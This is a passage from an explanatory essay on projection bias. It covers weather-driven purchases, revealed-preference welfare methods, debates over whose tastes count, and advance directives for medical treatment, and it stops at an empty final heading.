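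The 2012 version presented the car results as evidence of projection bias, but the published 2015 article presented both projection bias and salience as possible explanations.

Evidence from health insurance leaves the same two possibilities. Chang, Huang and Wang (2018), in *Something in the Air*, studied how daily air pollution affected sales of health insurance in China. Insurance pays out over a long period, so one smoggy day should make almost no difference to its value. But on days when pollution was one standard deviation higher (a measure of its typical variation), people bought 7.2% more contracts.

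Customers could cancel for free during a cooling-off period. If pollution was one standard deviation lower in that period than on the day they bought the insurance, they were 4.0% more likely to cancel. Pollution therefore seems to affect the decision to cancel as well as the decision to buy, and a customer who cancels when pollution falls may be giving up insurance that was worth having.

Projection bias could explain these results if people expect their current level of worry about their health to last, whether it is high on a smoggy day or low on a clear one. Salience is at least as plausible, because smog draws attention to illness. Good mood probably isn't the explanation, since people bought more insurance on the unpleasant days.

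Air conditioners may be a good further test, because people want them most when it is hot and then own them for years. *Daily temperature and sales of energy-using durables* (Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2024) uses an online retailer's records to study how the weather affects purchases of energy-using appliances. Projection bias and salience are again possible explanations.

A rise in air-conditioner sales during a heatwave would be weaker evidence of a mistake than a rise in convertible sales in November. The buyer may be able to use the air conditioner within a few days, when she needs it most, and she may have learned from the heat how uncomfortable her bedroom gets. The best evidence would be people also buying more air conditioners on unusually hot days at the very end of summer, or paying more for features they will rarely use.

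None of these studies isolates projection bias as well as the experiment in which tired workers changed their predictions about fresh workers. The experiments measured beliefs directly, while the purchase records show only what people did. The cinema study comes closest to ruling out salience, but extrapolation or reminders could still explain its results. Extrapolation and learning are unlikely explanations for the convertible results, but salience remains possible. Projection bias could explain all of the results, which would be simpler than a different explanation for each market, but a mixture of several effects would also fit them.

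### Sensitivity is not the same as overbuying

Salience and projection bias would both make buyers oversensitive to the weather, so which one causes the mistake matters less for the question of whether people buy too many durable goods. But the purchase records measure how much sales change with the weather, and don't directly show whether people buy too much on average.

Suppose the dealers in one area usually sell 260 convertibles for every 10,000 cars. According to the 2012 estimates, they would sell about 282 if it were 20°F warmer than normal. If cold weather has an equal and opposite effect, they would sell about 238 if it were 20°F colder. The average is still 260, but we can't tell from these figures whether people would buy 260 convertibles, 240, or some other number if they predicted their tastes correctly.

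Whether the errors lead to overbuying overall depends on whether people who pass up a car on a cold day come back on a warm one. In the coat example, customers did come back, so an extra cold day would mostly bring forward purchases they would soon have made anyway. Sales would rise on the cold day and fall afterwards. Researchers look for this same pattern when they test whether the weather only affects timing.

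A buyer may therefore still be making a mistake when the weather only brings her purchase forward, if she would have bought an unsuitable coat on the next cold day anyway. Convertible sales rose in warm weather without an offsetting drop, so many of the buyers probably wouldn't have come back for a convertible within the next few weeks. Someone who needs a car that month will buy a saloon if the weather is cold, and may not buy another car for years. Her choice resembles a single visit to the shop, where buyers miss out on a suitable convertible as often as they buy an unsuitable one.

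Sixty days may be too short a window for this test. Someone who doesn't buy a convertible in a cold November may not see another warm week until April, and the test wouldn't count a purchase made then. The results also concern each type of car's share of total sales. When one more person buys a convertible, one fewer buys something else, so even a permanent rise in the convertible share wouldn't mean that people were buying too many cars.

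The return data have a similar limit. A 30°F drop in temperature adds about six returns per 1,000 items, but the other 144 could include both coats that didn't fit and coats that people ordered on an ordinary chilly day and later regretted. Customers also keep some coats they regret buying, and the records omit coats they wrongly decided not to order. To measure overbuying, researchers would have to spend several months following both the buyers and the people who looked at the coat but didn't buy it, and find out how much the buyers wore it and how much the others would have.

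## What can an observer learn about true values from such choices?

To find out how many people buy coats by mistake, an observer needs to know what the coat is really worth to each buyer. Economists usually infer this from people's choices. If a customer pays $90 for a coat, they conclude that it is worth at least $90 to her. They call this practice revealed preference and rely on it when they argue that a tax or law makes people better or worse off.

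Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe the traditional method as observing what people choose while assuming they are fully rational. For a durable good, this includes assuming they predict their future tastes correctly. When a customer pays for a coat that will last 100 days, her choice shows what she expects those days to be worth to her, and it shows their true worth only if she is right.

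The method also assumes that people's satisfaction with an option doesn't depend on what else they could have chosen. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that without some such assumption, even unlimited data on perfectly rational choices can't show which situations make people better off. Someone may choose candy over an apple, yet be happier when only the apple is available because nothing tempts her. She may also never ask anyone to take the candy away, because asking would make her feel weak. Her choices would then look exactly like those of someone who prefers candy. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* raises the same concern about guilt, pride and anxiety about choosing. If people have such feelings, what they choose for themselves may not show what someone else should choose for them.

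Kőszegi and Rabin think the traditional assumptions are good enough in many cases. When people choose coats, whether other options were available probably matters little, but it is much riskier to assume that they correctly predict their future tastes.

### Why consistency tests miss the error

Economists can test whether choices are rational in the sense that they are consistent with each other. If a customer prefers the coat to the boots and the boots to the scarf, she should prefer the coat to the scarf. If she picks the coat from all three, she should still pick it when the scarves have sold out. Economists call such rules axioms of choice.

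Loewenstein and colleagues warn that a person with projection bias can pass every test of consistent choice in one-shot decisions. On a cold day, a buyer with this bias ranks a coat too high, but her ranking contains no contradictions. The tests compare her choices with each other, not with how she later feels about the coat.

People often regard inconsistency in their choices as a mistake. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen asked laboratory participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to obey, then had them choose between lotteries. When given the chance to revise choices that broke an axiom they had endorsed, many changed the choices to fit it. But this procedure would not prompt the coat buyer to revise anything, because mispredicting one's future tastes need not break an axiom.

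Her choices do contradict each other if an observer combines different days. On a cold day she prefers the coat to $110, and on a mild day she prefers $90 to the coat. Since she surely prefers $110 to $90, her choices form a cycle. A job-market paper by Dembo presents a way to measure such errors in one person's choices, assuming that the person has rational preferences but sometimes makes random mistakes in acting on them. The coat buyer's errors aren't random, because they vary with the weather.

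Treating these mistakes as random could give the wrong value. In the earlier ski jacket example, the buyer would pay $280 on one day in ten and $80 on the other nine. An observer who took $80 as her true value and $280 as a random mistake would conclude that the jacket is worth $80 to her, when it is worth $100.

### Purchases happen on the wrong days

The coat lasts 100 days, half of them cold, and is worth $1.50 on each cold day and $0.50 on each mild one, so its true value is $100. With α at 0.4, the buyer would pay up to $120 on a cold day and up to $80 on a mild one. Suppose an observer follows her for many years as the price varies and she replaces the coat whenever it wears out. If he records only the highest price at which she buys, he will conclude that the coat is worth $120 to her.

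This is selection, where the data leave out some cases for a reason related to what the observer wants to measure. She buys at a price above $80 only on cold days, when she overestimates the coat's value by $20. When she underestimates it, she leaves without buying, so those cases don't appear in the sales records.

More sales records don't solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 customers like her each visit the shop five times while the coat costs $110. About 970 of them buy it, and each buyer loses $10, or about $9,700 altogether. An observer who relies on revealed preference would conclude that every buyer gained or at least broke even.

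Data on the visits when she didn't buy would help the observer. If he knew the most she would have paid on every visit, he could average the figures and get $100, provided she visited equally often in both kinds of weather. If four in five visits fell on cold days, the average would be $112. He should therefore weight her valuations by how often she will wear the coat in each kind of weather, not by how often she shops in it.

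The observer could also settle for a range. The buyer buys below $80 in any weather and never buys above $120. If projection bias is her only error, her true value must lie between those prices, whatever α is. But even this range is useful only if the observer knows what kind of error she makes.

### What could explain a $40 gap?

Suppose the observer learns that she would pay $40 more for the coat on a cold day than on a mild one. As with the catalogue orders, he can't work out α from this unless he also knows how much more a day's wear is really worth in cold weather. The gap equals α times 100 days times that difference, so an α of 0.4 with a difference of $1 fits just as well as an α of 0.8 with a difference of $0.50 (in the second case, a day's wear would be worth $1.25 in cold weather and $0.75 in mild weather).

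Many other combinations of α and the daily difference also fit the $40 gap. If the coat's value averages $1 a day and is never negative, the daily difference can't exceed $2, so α must be at least 0.2, but the gap doesn't narrow α down further.

The coat is worth $100 whether α is 0.4 or 0.8, so the observer needs α only to work out the coat's value in other climates. If she moved to a place where every day was cold, the coat would be worth $150 to her with an α of 0.4, but only $125 with an α of 0.8.

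A buyer with no bias could produce the same gap if she learned something lasting from the weather. Suppose she has just moved to an unfamiliar town and thinks it equally likely that 82% or 18% of days there are cold. If her first day is cold, the colder climate becomes much more likely, so she should expect about 70% of later days to be cold, and the coat is worth about $120 to her. If her first day is mild, she should expect about 30% of later days to be cold, and the coat is worth about $80.

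If her initial beliefs about the town were reasonable, this newcomer is right to buy the coat for $110 on a cold day, because people in her position gain about $10 on average. The observer would be wrong to average her two valuations, because the difference between them reflects real information.

Seeing the same customer twice would help an observer tell whether she is the newcomer or the buyer with projection bias. After one cold day and one mild day, the newcomer is back to even odds and should value the coat at $100. The buyer with projection bias values it at $80 on the mild day, however many cold days she has seen. But an observer who sees each customer only once can't make this comparison.

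A buyer may also predict her tastes correctly but mispredict the states she will be in. Suppose a lifelong resident knows that the coat is worth $1.50 on a cold day and $0.50 on a mild one. On cold days she expects 70% of the next 100 days to be cold, and on mild days she expects 30%, when the true figure is always 50%. She too would pay $120 in cold weather and $80 in mild weather, so her purchases look the same as those of the buyer with projection bias. Weather records could correct her error, but they would not help the buyer with projection bias, who already knows how many cold days to expect.

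Some errors about states produce no gap. If the resident expected 70% of days to be cold whatever the weather, she would pay $120 for the coat on any day. The observer would see stable choices and conclude that the coat was worth $120. Any range he drew from her choices would exclude the true value of $100.

### Bids for a single day

These buyers look alike because the price of the coat combines 100 days of use. An observer could tell them apart better by asking about one day at a time. Suppose he asks a buyer what she would pay to use a coat on one particular day in January. She gives one bid that applies if that day is cold and another that applies if it is mild. He asks her on a cold day in October and again on a mild day that month.

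| Type of buyer | Asked when cold, for a cold day | Asked when cold, for a mild day | Asked when mild, for a cold day | Asked when mild, for a mild day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection bias, α = 0.4 | $1.50 | $0.90 | $1.10 | $0.50 |
| Projection bias, α = 0.8 | $1.25 | $1.15 | $0.85 | $0.75 |
| Expects too many or too few cold days | $1.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Salience, giving warmth 20% too much or too little weight | $1.80 | $0.60 | $1.20 | $0.40 |

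All four buyers would pay $120 for the whole coat on a cold day and $80 on a mild one, but their bids for single days differ. With projection bias, the weather in October brings the two January bids closer together than they should be. The buyer who only misjudges the number of cold days makes the same bids in all weather. Under salience, a cold day in October raises both bids by the same proportion, so the bid for a cold day in January is always three times the bid for a mild one.

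The bids also determine α. It equals the difference between what she bids for a mild day when it is cold and when it is mild, divided by the true difference between cold and mild days. In the table's first example, α is $0.40 divided by $1, or 0.4. In the second, it is $0.40 divided by $0.50, or 0.8.

The newcomer makes the same bids as the resident who misjudges the number of cold days, because both know what a coat is worth in each kind of weather. To tell them apart, the observer would have to compare their expectations with weather records and with what each could have known. Someone who learned on a cold day how badly she tolerates the cold would raise her bid for cold days and, unlike the buyer with projection bias, keep it high when the weather turned mild.

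The snack and buprenorphine experiments used a simpler version of this design, in which people in different states chose for the same future occasion. Kőszegi and Rabin find the buprenorphine result persuasive because all the participants were long-time addicts choosing for a situation they knew well. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore don't think inexperience explains why those who had just had their dose valued the later one less.

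Researchers who use such designs assume that a person's present state gives her no information about the later occasion. If an addict who has a strong craving today will probably have one in five days, he has good reason to value the later dose more. When researchers compare different people, they must also assume that the groups would have made the same choices in the same state. Random assignment makes this more likely.

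### Plans, returns and reports of satisfaction

If an observer can't arrange such bids, he can compare what people plan with what they do. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest looking for projection bias in reversals such as the buyer's change of mind about the $90 coat. The observer must assume that she learned nothing relevant in between and that her stated plan was a forecast rather than only a hope.

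The observer must also rule out other reasons for breaking plans, such as present bias. Loewenstein and colleagues note that charitable giving, like saving, could distinguish projection bias from present bias when people are getting poorer, because projection bias would lead them to give more than they planned and present bias would lead them to give less.

Returns show an actual change of mind, but they don't show which decision was right. The buyer with projection bias is right to return the coat on a mild day if it cost $110, but wrong if it cost $90. An observer who counts every return as a mistaken purchase therefore assumes that people judge better at home than in the shop. Unbiased customers may return things too. If the newcomer buys the coat for $110 after a cold day and the next day is mild, she now values it at $100 and sensibly returns it. Conlin and colleagues had to assume a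 particular model of ordering and returning before they could estimate α from return rates.

The observer could instead ask owners how satisfied they are. If the buyer reported every evening what the coat had been worth to her that day, the reports would add up to $100 over its life. The observer wouldn't need a theory of how she chose. But the buyer would have to use the same scale throughout, and each question would have to be about that day only. If the observer asked her on a cold day whether the coat was a good buy overall, she would have to predict the days ahead, and might make the same error as in the shop.

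When the reasons for people's choices are unclear, their reports of general happiness can also show whether a situation is good for them. Suppose people always choose one of two options, but are happier when only the other is available. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that an observer who finds this has learned which situation is better for them, even if he can't tell whether their choice was a mistake. In principle, he could randomly offer the $110 coat to some customers and compare their happiness with that of the others. But a loss of $10 spread over 100 days would be far too small to detect, so the method is better suited to decisions with large effects, such as where to live.

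### Inferring the mistake from behaviour

Rabin, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, argues with Kőszegi in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) that people's preferences can be revealed in behaviour "even if they are not implemented by behavior", that is, even when people choose badly. To find those preferences, an observer has to work out what a person was trying to do and how she went wrong.

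They illustrate this with a person who bets on a fair coin. After six heads in a row, she bets on tails, even though a winning bet on heads would be more likely to pay out. If she values money equally whichever way the coin lands, she must believe tails is more likely. She seems to hold the "gambler's fallacy", the belief that tails is now due.

Knowing this helps to interpret her other choices. Suppose that after six heads, she would rather get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads than the reverse, and that after six tails, she prefers the reverse. Her choices look arbitrary unless we account for the fallacy, which lets us understand them as attempts to get blueberries, although they don't make her any more likely to get them.

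The observer starts with a weak assumption about preferences, usually that people want more money, so that he can infer their beliefs from their bets. He then compares those beliefs with the facts. If the beliefs are wrong, he looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour in other settings, and uses that theory to infer what people want.

Suppose the coat buyer can bet on her own future behaviour. On a cold day, she learns that she will have another chance to buy the coat for $100 on a mild day next month. She can choose to receive $1 if she buys it then, or $1 if she doesn't. She values the coat at $120 and expects to value it the same next month, so she chooses the reward for buying. When the mild day comes, she values the coat at $80 and doesn't buy it.

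Kőszegi and Rabin need two conditions to infer her belief from this bet. The reward must be too small to change what she does, and she must prefer to attach it to the option she will choose. The first condition holds because her valuation is $20 away from the price, and the second is hard to doubt. Her bet therefore reveals a false belief about what she will do.

A lost bet doesn't show why the buyer's belief was false. A resident who overestimates the number of future cold days when the weather is cold would place the same bet and also lose. The observer can distinguish this resident from a buyer who mispredicts their own tastes by asking each to bet on the weather.

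Kőszegi and Rabin describe a way to make such a bet reveal an exact probability. The buyer names a number q between 0 and 1, and then the observer draws a number r at random. If r is below q, the buyer gets a ticket that pays $1 with probability 1 − r if a certain day is cold. Otherwise, her ticket pays $1 with probability r if that day is mild.

She does best by naming the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance of a cold day. If r is 0.6, the cold-day ticket gives her a 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% chance of winning, and the mild-day ticket gives her 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. If r is 0.8, the mild-day ticket is better, by 24% to 14%. The two are equal when r is 0.7, so she should name 0.7. On a cold day, the resident who mispredicts the weather would name 0.7, while the buyer who mispredicts only her tastes would name 0.5.

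This works only if money is worth the same to her in all weather. If cold days bring high heating bills, she may want extra money then and name a higher number, even though she has the odds right. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge this problem and give the example of an investor whose stock market bets reflect both her beliefs and her need for money if the market falls.

### From the mistake to the value of the coat

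An observer who believes that a person has projection bias can use the theory to decide which of her choices to trust. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest trusting the choices she makes about a state while she is in it. When she is hungry, for example, she knows what food is worth to a hungry person.

An observer who can rank a person's options within each state also needs to compare benefits across states. Kőszegi and Rabin ask whether someone would gain more from a full meal when slightly hungry or from an appetizer when very hungry. Her own choice between these can't settle the question, because her present hunger distorts it. They propose measuring both benefits against something whose value doesn't change with her state, such as retirement savings.

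For the coat, the observer takes her bid for a cold day, made in cold weather, and her bid for a mild day, made in mild weather. If α is 0.4, these bids are $1.50 and $0.50, and fifty days of each add up to $100, the true value. If α is 0.8, they are $1.25 and $0.75, and the total is again $100. The method therefore works in the case Kőszegi and Rabin designed it for, and the observer doesn't need to know α.

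Kőszegi and Rabin say that the method also works for some other biases. The resident who misjudges the number of cold days makes the same bids of $1.50 and $0.50, which again give the coat a value of $100. But the method works only if the buyer judges correctly in some state, and a buyer affected by salience misjudges warmth in all weather. The two bids the observer trusts are then $1.80 and $0.40, which give a value of $110. He might notice that her other bids imply different values of α, 0.14 when she is asked in cold weather and 0.43 when she is asked in mild weather. But real people with projection bias may also make larger errors in one direction than in the other, so this mismatch wouldn't prove his theory wrong.

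He could also go wrong by measuring value in dollars. If heating bills make a dollar worth 20% more to her on cold days, she will bid only $1.25 for a cold day's use that would otherwise be worth $1.50. He will then value the coat at $87.50. Having her pay from long-term savings would reduce this problem, but only if she thinks of those savings as separate from the money for this month's bills.

An observer could instead rely on the choices people make after they have experienced the options. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) sets out a class of models in which people make mistakes at first but stop once they have this experience, so their later choices would reveal their true preferences.

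Projection bias probably doesn't disappear easily with experience. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning in which participants bid for an object on behalf of buyers. Over five rounds, with feedback after each, they learned to raise bids that had been too low. But when the researchers switched to another object of similar value, they bid too low again. They had learned how much owners wanted for one object, but not that people generally become attached to what they own. A coat buyer might learn what one coat is worth to her and still overpay for a ski jacket.

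### Moods and chance events

The coat is an easy case because the observer can look up the weather, but he usually can't find out how hungry or enthusiastic a customer was. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that a population's choices could still reveal mistaken predictions.

Suppose a canteen offers 20 dishes, and each accounts for 5% of orders. A week ahead, each customer may bet $1 at even odds on which dish she will order. Customers who know they can't predict their tastes on the day should decline. If everyone confidently bets and only 5% order the dish they named, they lose an average of $0.90 each.

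Such a result would show that people are too sure of their future tastes, whatever their moods. Projection bias could explain it, since people would expect to keep wanting what they want now. But they might also be overconfident for some other reason, and the observer couldn't tell which without knowing what state they were in when they named the dish.

Bets are also harder to interpret when behavior varies by chance. Someone who watches television on three evenings out of four may know those odds and still bet that she will exercise, because the bet gives her an extra reason to do so. Kőszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to elicit beliefs in such cases. They think projection bias is easier to detect, because a wish for self-control doesn't explain why a person's bets would change with her present state. Someone who wanted to stop herself buying the coat on mild days would want this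 whatever the weather when she placed the bet.

### When two theories fit

Kőszegi and Rabin accept that no set of choices can refute every theory in which people choose rationally, because an economist can always invent preferences that fit the behaviour. The coat buyer, for example, might get more pleasure from a coat if she bought it on a cold day, in which case it really is worth $120 to her. Kőszegi and Rabin object that such theories explain behaviour only after the fact. Explaining the evidence this way would require one unusual preference for coats, another for snacks and another for buprenorphine, while projection bias predicts all three patterns.

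This is a good reason to prefer projection bias as an explanation of many results together, but it doesn't show that projection bias explains each one. For example, people who move to a wealthier neighbourhood and end up less happy may not have foreseen that they would compare themselves with their new neighbours. But Kőszegi and Rabin point out that the move may not have been a mistake, because these people may have foreseen the comparison and known they would feel even worse about letting envy decide where they lived.

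An observer can sometimes tell that a person has made a mistake, but not which choice was mistaken. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a pregnant woman who, before labour, prefers to give birth without anaesthetics and predicts that she will, but asks for them during labour. If she has projection bias, she underestimated the pain beforehand, and her later choice is better for her. If she has a self-control problem, she would have been better off committing to her earlier choice.

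Economists can look for predictions that separate the two theories. For example, they could ask her during labour what she would want at a later birth. If she had underestimated the pain, she should want anaesthetics next time as well. If she is giving in to immediate pain against her own wishes, she should still want to do without them at the later birth.

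## Whose tastes count as the true ones, the buyer's or the later owner's?

Calling the $110 coat a mistake assumes that the purchase should be judged by the owner's tastes while she wears the coat, when it is worth only $100 to her. But on the cold day when she bought it, she preferred the coat to the money. Anyone who says she was wrong needs a reason to favor her later tastes over her earlier ones.

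### The buyer's own aim

Loewenstein and colleagues count the later owner's tastes as the true ones because the buyer is trying to satisfy them. In their model, she tries to maximise her true utility over time and fails only because she mispredicts it. The hungry shopper buys pastries for Wednesday in order to enjoy them on Wednesday. If she then gets only $2 of enjoyment from a $4 box, she has failed by her own standard, not one imposed by an economist.

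This standard relies on what the later owner feels on each day of use. It doesn't use her overall verdict on any one day, because that verdict is also a forecast.

The argument also applies only to things that people buy to use later. Someone who buys a coat to cheer herself up on a miserable afternoon may get what she wanted within the hour, even if she never wears it.

Loewenstein and colleagues are cautious about treating every effect of the bias as harmful. Someone who underestimates how well she would adapt to paraplegia may drive more carefully as a result. If she would otherwise be too careless, her false forecast helps her by partly offsetting that carelessness. But they see no reason to expect projection bias to offset other errors more often than it worsens them.

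### Judging welfare by choices alone

Many economists are reluctant to use any standard other than choice. Bernheim argues that attempts to measure well-being, directly or by inferring it from choices, run into serious conceptual difficulties. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (working paper 2008, journal article 2009), Bernheim and Rangel instead define welfare through choices, without asking what true preferences lie behind them.

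They describe each decision as a set of options plus an "ancillary condition", such as the order of the items on a list. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside planner wouldn't treat as relevant to the person's welfare. Their criterion counts one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the criterion doesn't rank them.

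To apply this to the coat, an analyst has to decide whether the weather is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the condition would still matter if somebody else made the decision for her. The weather on the days when she wears the coat would matter, so it is part of what she is buying. The weather on the day of the purchase would not. (They treat hunger similarly, as something that belongs in the description of the option when it affects how the person experiences it.) With α at 0.4, the two standards give these results:

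| Price | What she does | Judged by her tastes during use | Judged by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | Buys in any weather | She should buy | Buying is better |
| $90 | Buys only on cold days | She should buy | No ranking |
| $110 | Buys only on cold days | She shouldn't buy | No ranking |
| $130 | Never buys | She shouldn't buy | Not buying is better |

Between $80 and $120, her choices conflict, and the criterion accepts both. Bernheim and Rangel think her choices show only that conflict. They don't claim that a true value lies somewhere in that range, whereas an observer who believes in one would.

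They prove that their ranking is never circular, however inconsistent her choices are, provided that she would choose something from every set of options. If she would choose an option from a set, the ranking also never places another option in that set above it. Any other criterion with this second property ranks fewer options than theirs.

One objection is that the criterion cannot rank the options at exactly the prices where projection bias does harm. Bernheim and Rangel accept that it may rank few options when choices conflict badly. When the bias is weak, it leaves the options unranked at fewer prices. With α at 0.04, those prices would run only from $98 to $102.

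Asking the buyer which of her choices to trust doesn't help much, because on a cold day she would trust the choice she makes on cold days. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer is itself a choice, so deferring to it raises the same question about whether to trust it.

### Which choices to set aside

Bernheim and Rangel do allow an analyst to disregard a choice if psychology or neuroscience provides evidence that the person overlooked an option, forgot a relevant fact, learned too slowly from experience or wrongly forecast the consequences. They call such a choice a mistake if it contradicts the person's other choices for which there is no such evidence. Their example is the American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road.

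Bernheim and Rangel say that a mistake lies in how a person understands her options. A buyer who expects 70 of the next 100 days to be cold, when only 50 will be, clearly makes such a mistake. A buyer with projection bias is harder to classify, because she has the weather right and misjudges only her own future tastes. She misunderstands her options only if her later feelings count as part of them.

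Their work on addiction suggests that they would count those feelings. They argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction when the user sees things she associates with the drug. They therefore disregard choices she makes around those cues.

If mispredicting a feeling is enough to disqualify a choice, though, the analyst must also set aside the buyer's choices on mild days, because the buyer misjudges the coat in all weather. That leaves no usable choice about the whole coat. The analyst could still add up what the buyer would pay each day for that day's use, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's method, and get $100, the same value that her tastes during use give. But this assumes that the coat's value is the sum of the values of each day's use.

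So the choice-based view and the view based on later tastes can agree about the coat if there is good evidence of misprediction. Without that evidence, there is still a right answer under Loewenstein and colleagues' standard, while under Bernheim and Rangel's the analyst should not discard either choice.

### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Some critics think economists shouldn't correct choices in this way at all. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a common procedure in behavioural economics that they call "preference purification". Economists treat departures from rational choice as mistakes, then try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this procedure treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological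 shell, and that psychology doesn't support this picture.

Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. She may have made no error of reasoning, and better reasoning might still leave her wanting whichever is in front. In that case, she has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for an economist to recover.

Infante and colleagues want policy to make it easier for people to choose, rather than to satisfy preferences an expert has reconstructed. This would favour a right to return the coat, which gives the buyer an extra option, over a compulsory waiting period, which takes one away. Thoma (2020) considers the critique powerful and describes the problem behind it as how to avoid paternalism. In her account, economists wanted to measure people's welfare by their own preferences, but people's choices change with differences in context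 that don't seem to matter.

This critique applies less to projection bias than to many other errors. The shopper will feel her Wednesday appetite when Wednesday comes, so anyone can compare it with what she predicted on Saturday, without assuming that she had a hidden preference then. The critique applies more to salience. To say that a buyer gives warmth 20% too much weight, an economist needs to know the correct weight, and the buyer may not use that weight in any weather.

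Still, the formula for projection bias assumes a fixed utility function u(c, s), which gives the value of every option in every state on a single scale. Suppose the owner enjoys her coat less whenever she stands next to somebody with a better one. An economist can add this to the description of her state, but the more such influences there are, the less meaningful it is to speak of the coat's true value to her.

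Defenders of purification usually reply that they don't need to assume an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops this reply by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an economist can ask what a person would prefer if her attitudes were coherent, without claiming that a coherent agent exists inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, to whom they are replying, doesn't fully endorse the view they criticize.

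The structural account may rescue purification in general, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the coat purchase, which is that the buyer has a false belief about the coat's worth. Her attitudes on a cold day already fit together, since she wants a coat that is worth its price, believes that this one is, and buys it.

### Advance directives

In an advance directive, a person states what medical treatment she would want if she became too ill to decide. This assumes that a healthy person can judge what she would want as a patient. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt this because of a survey in which 10% of healthy people but 42% of cancer patients said they would accept chemotherapy for three more months of life.

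Suppose that 100 healthy people write directives in line with those answers, then fall ill and come to feel as the patients did. At least 32 of the 90 who refused the treatment would now want it. That is a serious error rate for a life-and-death decision, but most of the refusals would still be right, since 58% of the patients also refused.

Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990), in *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, give a fuller picture of the gap. They asked 100 cancer patients and 100 matched controls how much benefit would make an intensive treatment worthwhile:

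| Possible benefit | Median patient would accept | Median control would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure | 1% | 50% |
| Longer life | 12 months | 24–60 months |
| Chance of relief from symptoms | 10% | 75% |

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that healthy people don't foresee how much more they will value time when death is near. That could explain the first two rows. It explains the third less well, because relieving symptoms doesn't necessarily prolong life. Perhaps healthy people also underestimate how much they would want the relief.

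The patients may have been the ones who mispredicted, by underestimating how unpleasant the treatment would be. Slevin and colleagues sent half of the patients the questionnaire again three months after treatment began. The 50 who completed it a second time gave answers that didn't differ significantly from their first. This makes it less likely that the patients had badly misjudged the treatment, though 50 patients are too few to rule out moderate changes of mind.

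Patients may also have false beliefs about their illness. *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences* (1998) reports that patients with advanced colon or lung cancer overestimated their chances of surviving for six months, while their doctors estimated them quite accurately. Patients who preferred life-extending therapy were more likely to have aggressive treatment, but their survival was no better after the researchers adjusted for known differences in prognosis. The question in the chemotherapy survey fixed the benefit at three months, which should limit the effect of such optimism, though some patients may have privately expected to gain more.

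Patients' feelings also change from day to day. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care rated their will to live on a 100-point scale. Their ratings fluctuated by an average of 30% over 12 hours and by more than 60% over 30 days. A patient who refuses treatment on a bad morning may be projecting her current feelings onto the weeks ahead, just as the healthy person did. Asking her several times would be safer than relying on either her old directive or her latest answer.

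When all of a person's relevant choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. If the patient can no longer answer, doctors could ask what conscious patients with the same illness and a similar outlook decide. For the three months of chemotherapy, that evidence would favour refusal for most people, but doctors couldn't use it to identify the minority who would have accepted.

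### When the illness changes what she values

So far, the healthy person and the patient have both wanted a life they would consider good, and one of them has misjudged how to get it. But a serious illness can also change what a person cares about. Someone who prized her independence may come to care more about living to see her grandchild's first birthday. The directive she wrote when healthy then expresses values she no longer holds, and it isn't obvious that she made a mistake in writing it.

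The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), examines choices that lead to such changes. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences. Having a child may be both. Paul argues that a person can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much she would value it. Asking people who have already made the change doesn't settle the matter either, because they judge it by the values it gave them.

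Paul suggests that a person can instead decide whether she wants to discover who she would become. This suits parenthood better than cancer, which nobody chooses. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that someone who doesn't know how much she will value an outcome can estimate it from the evidence, as she would anything else she is uncertain about. A healthy person may be unable to imagine dying of cancer, but she can learn that about four in ten patients would accept the chemotherapy. If she then writes her directive as though her chance of accepting it were one in ten, she has still mispredicted.

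Better estimates don't tell her whose values to follow. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person decide by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves, and he leaves her considerable freedom in choosing the weights. Suppose the healthy writer considers the treatment 10 units worse than comfort care, and the patient she becomes will consider it 20 units better. If w is the writer's weight and 1 − w the patient's, the treatment scores

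20(1 − w) − 10w = 20 − 30w

so she should refuse it only if w is above two-thirds. The calculation requires a common scale for the two selves' values, which is hard to justify when the selves disagree about what matters.

With only a present and a future self, Pettigrew's average has the same form as the formula for projection bias. A person who gives her present self a weight of w makes the same choices as someone with an α of w. But the person with projection bias mispredicts what she will want later, while Pettigrew's chooser may know exactly what she will want and still give her present values some weight.

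The second attitude would be strange for the pastries but is quite reasonable for a directive. A shopper who knew that the box would be worth only $2 to her on Wednesday would hardly pay $4 for it just because she was hungry on Saturday. A woman writing a directive may foresee that fear will make her ask for every possible treatment, and refuse such treatment in advance because she doesn't want her life to end that way.

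### Where misprediction ends

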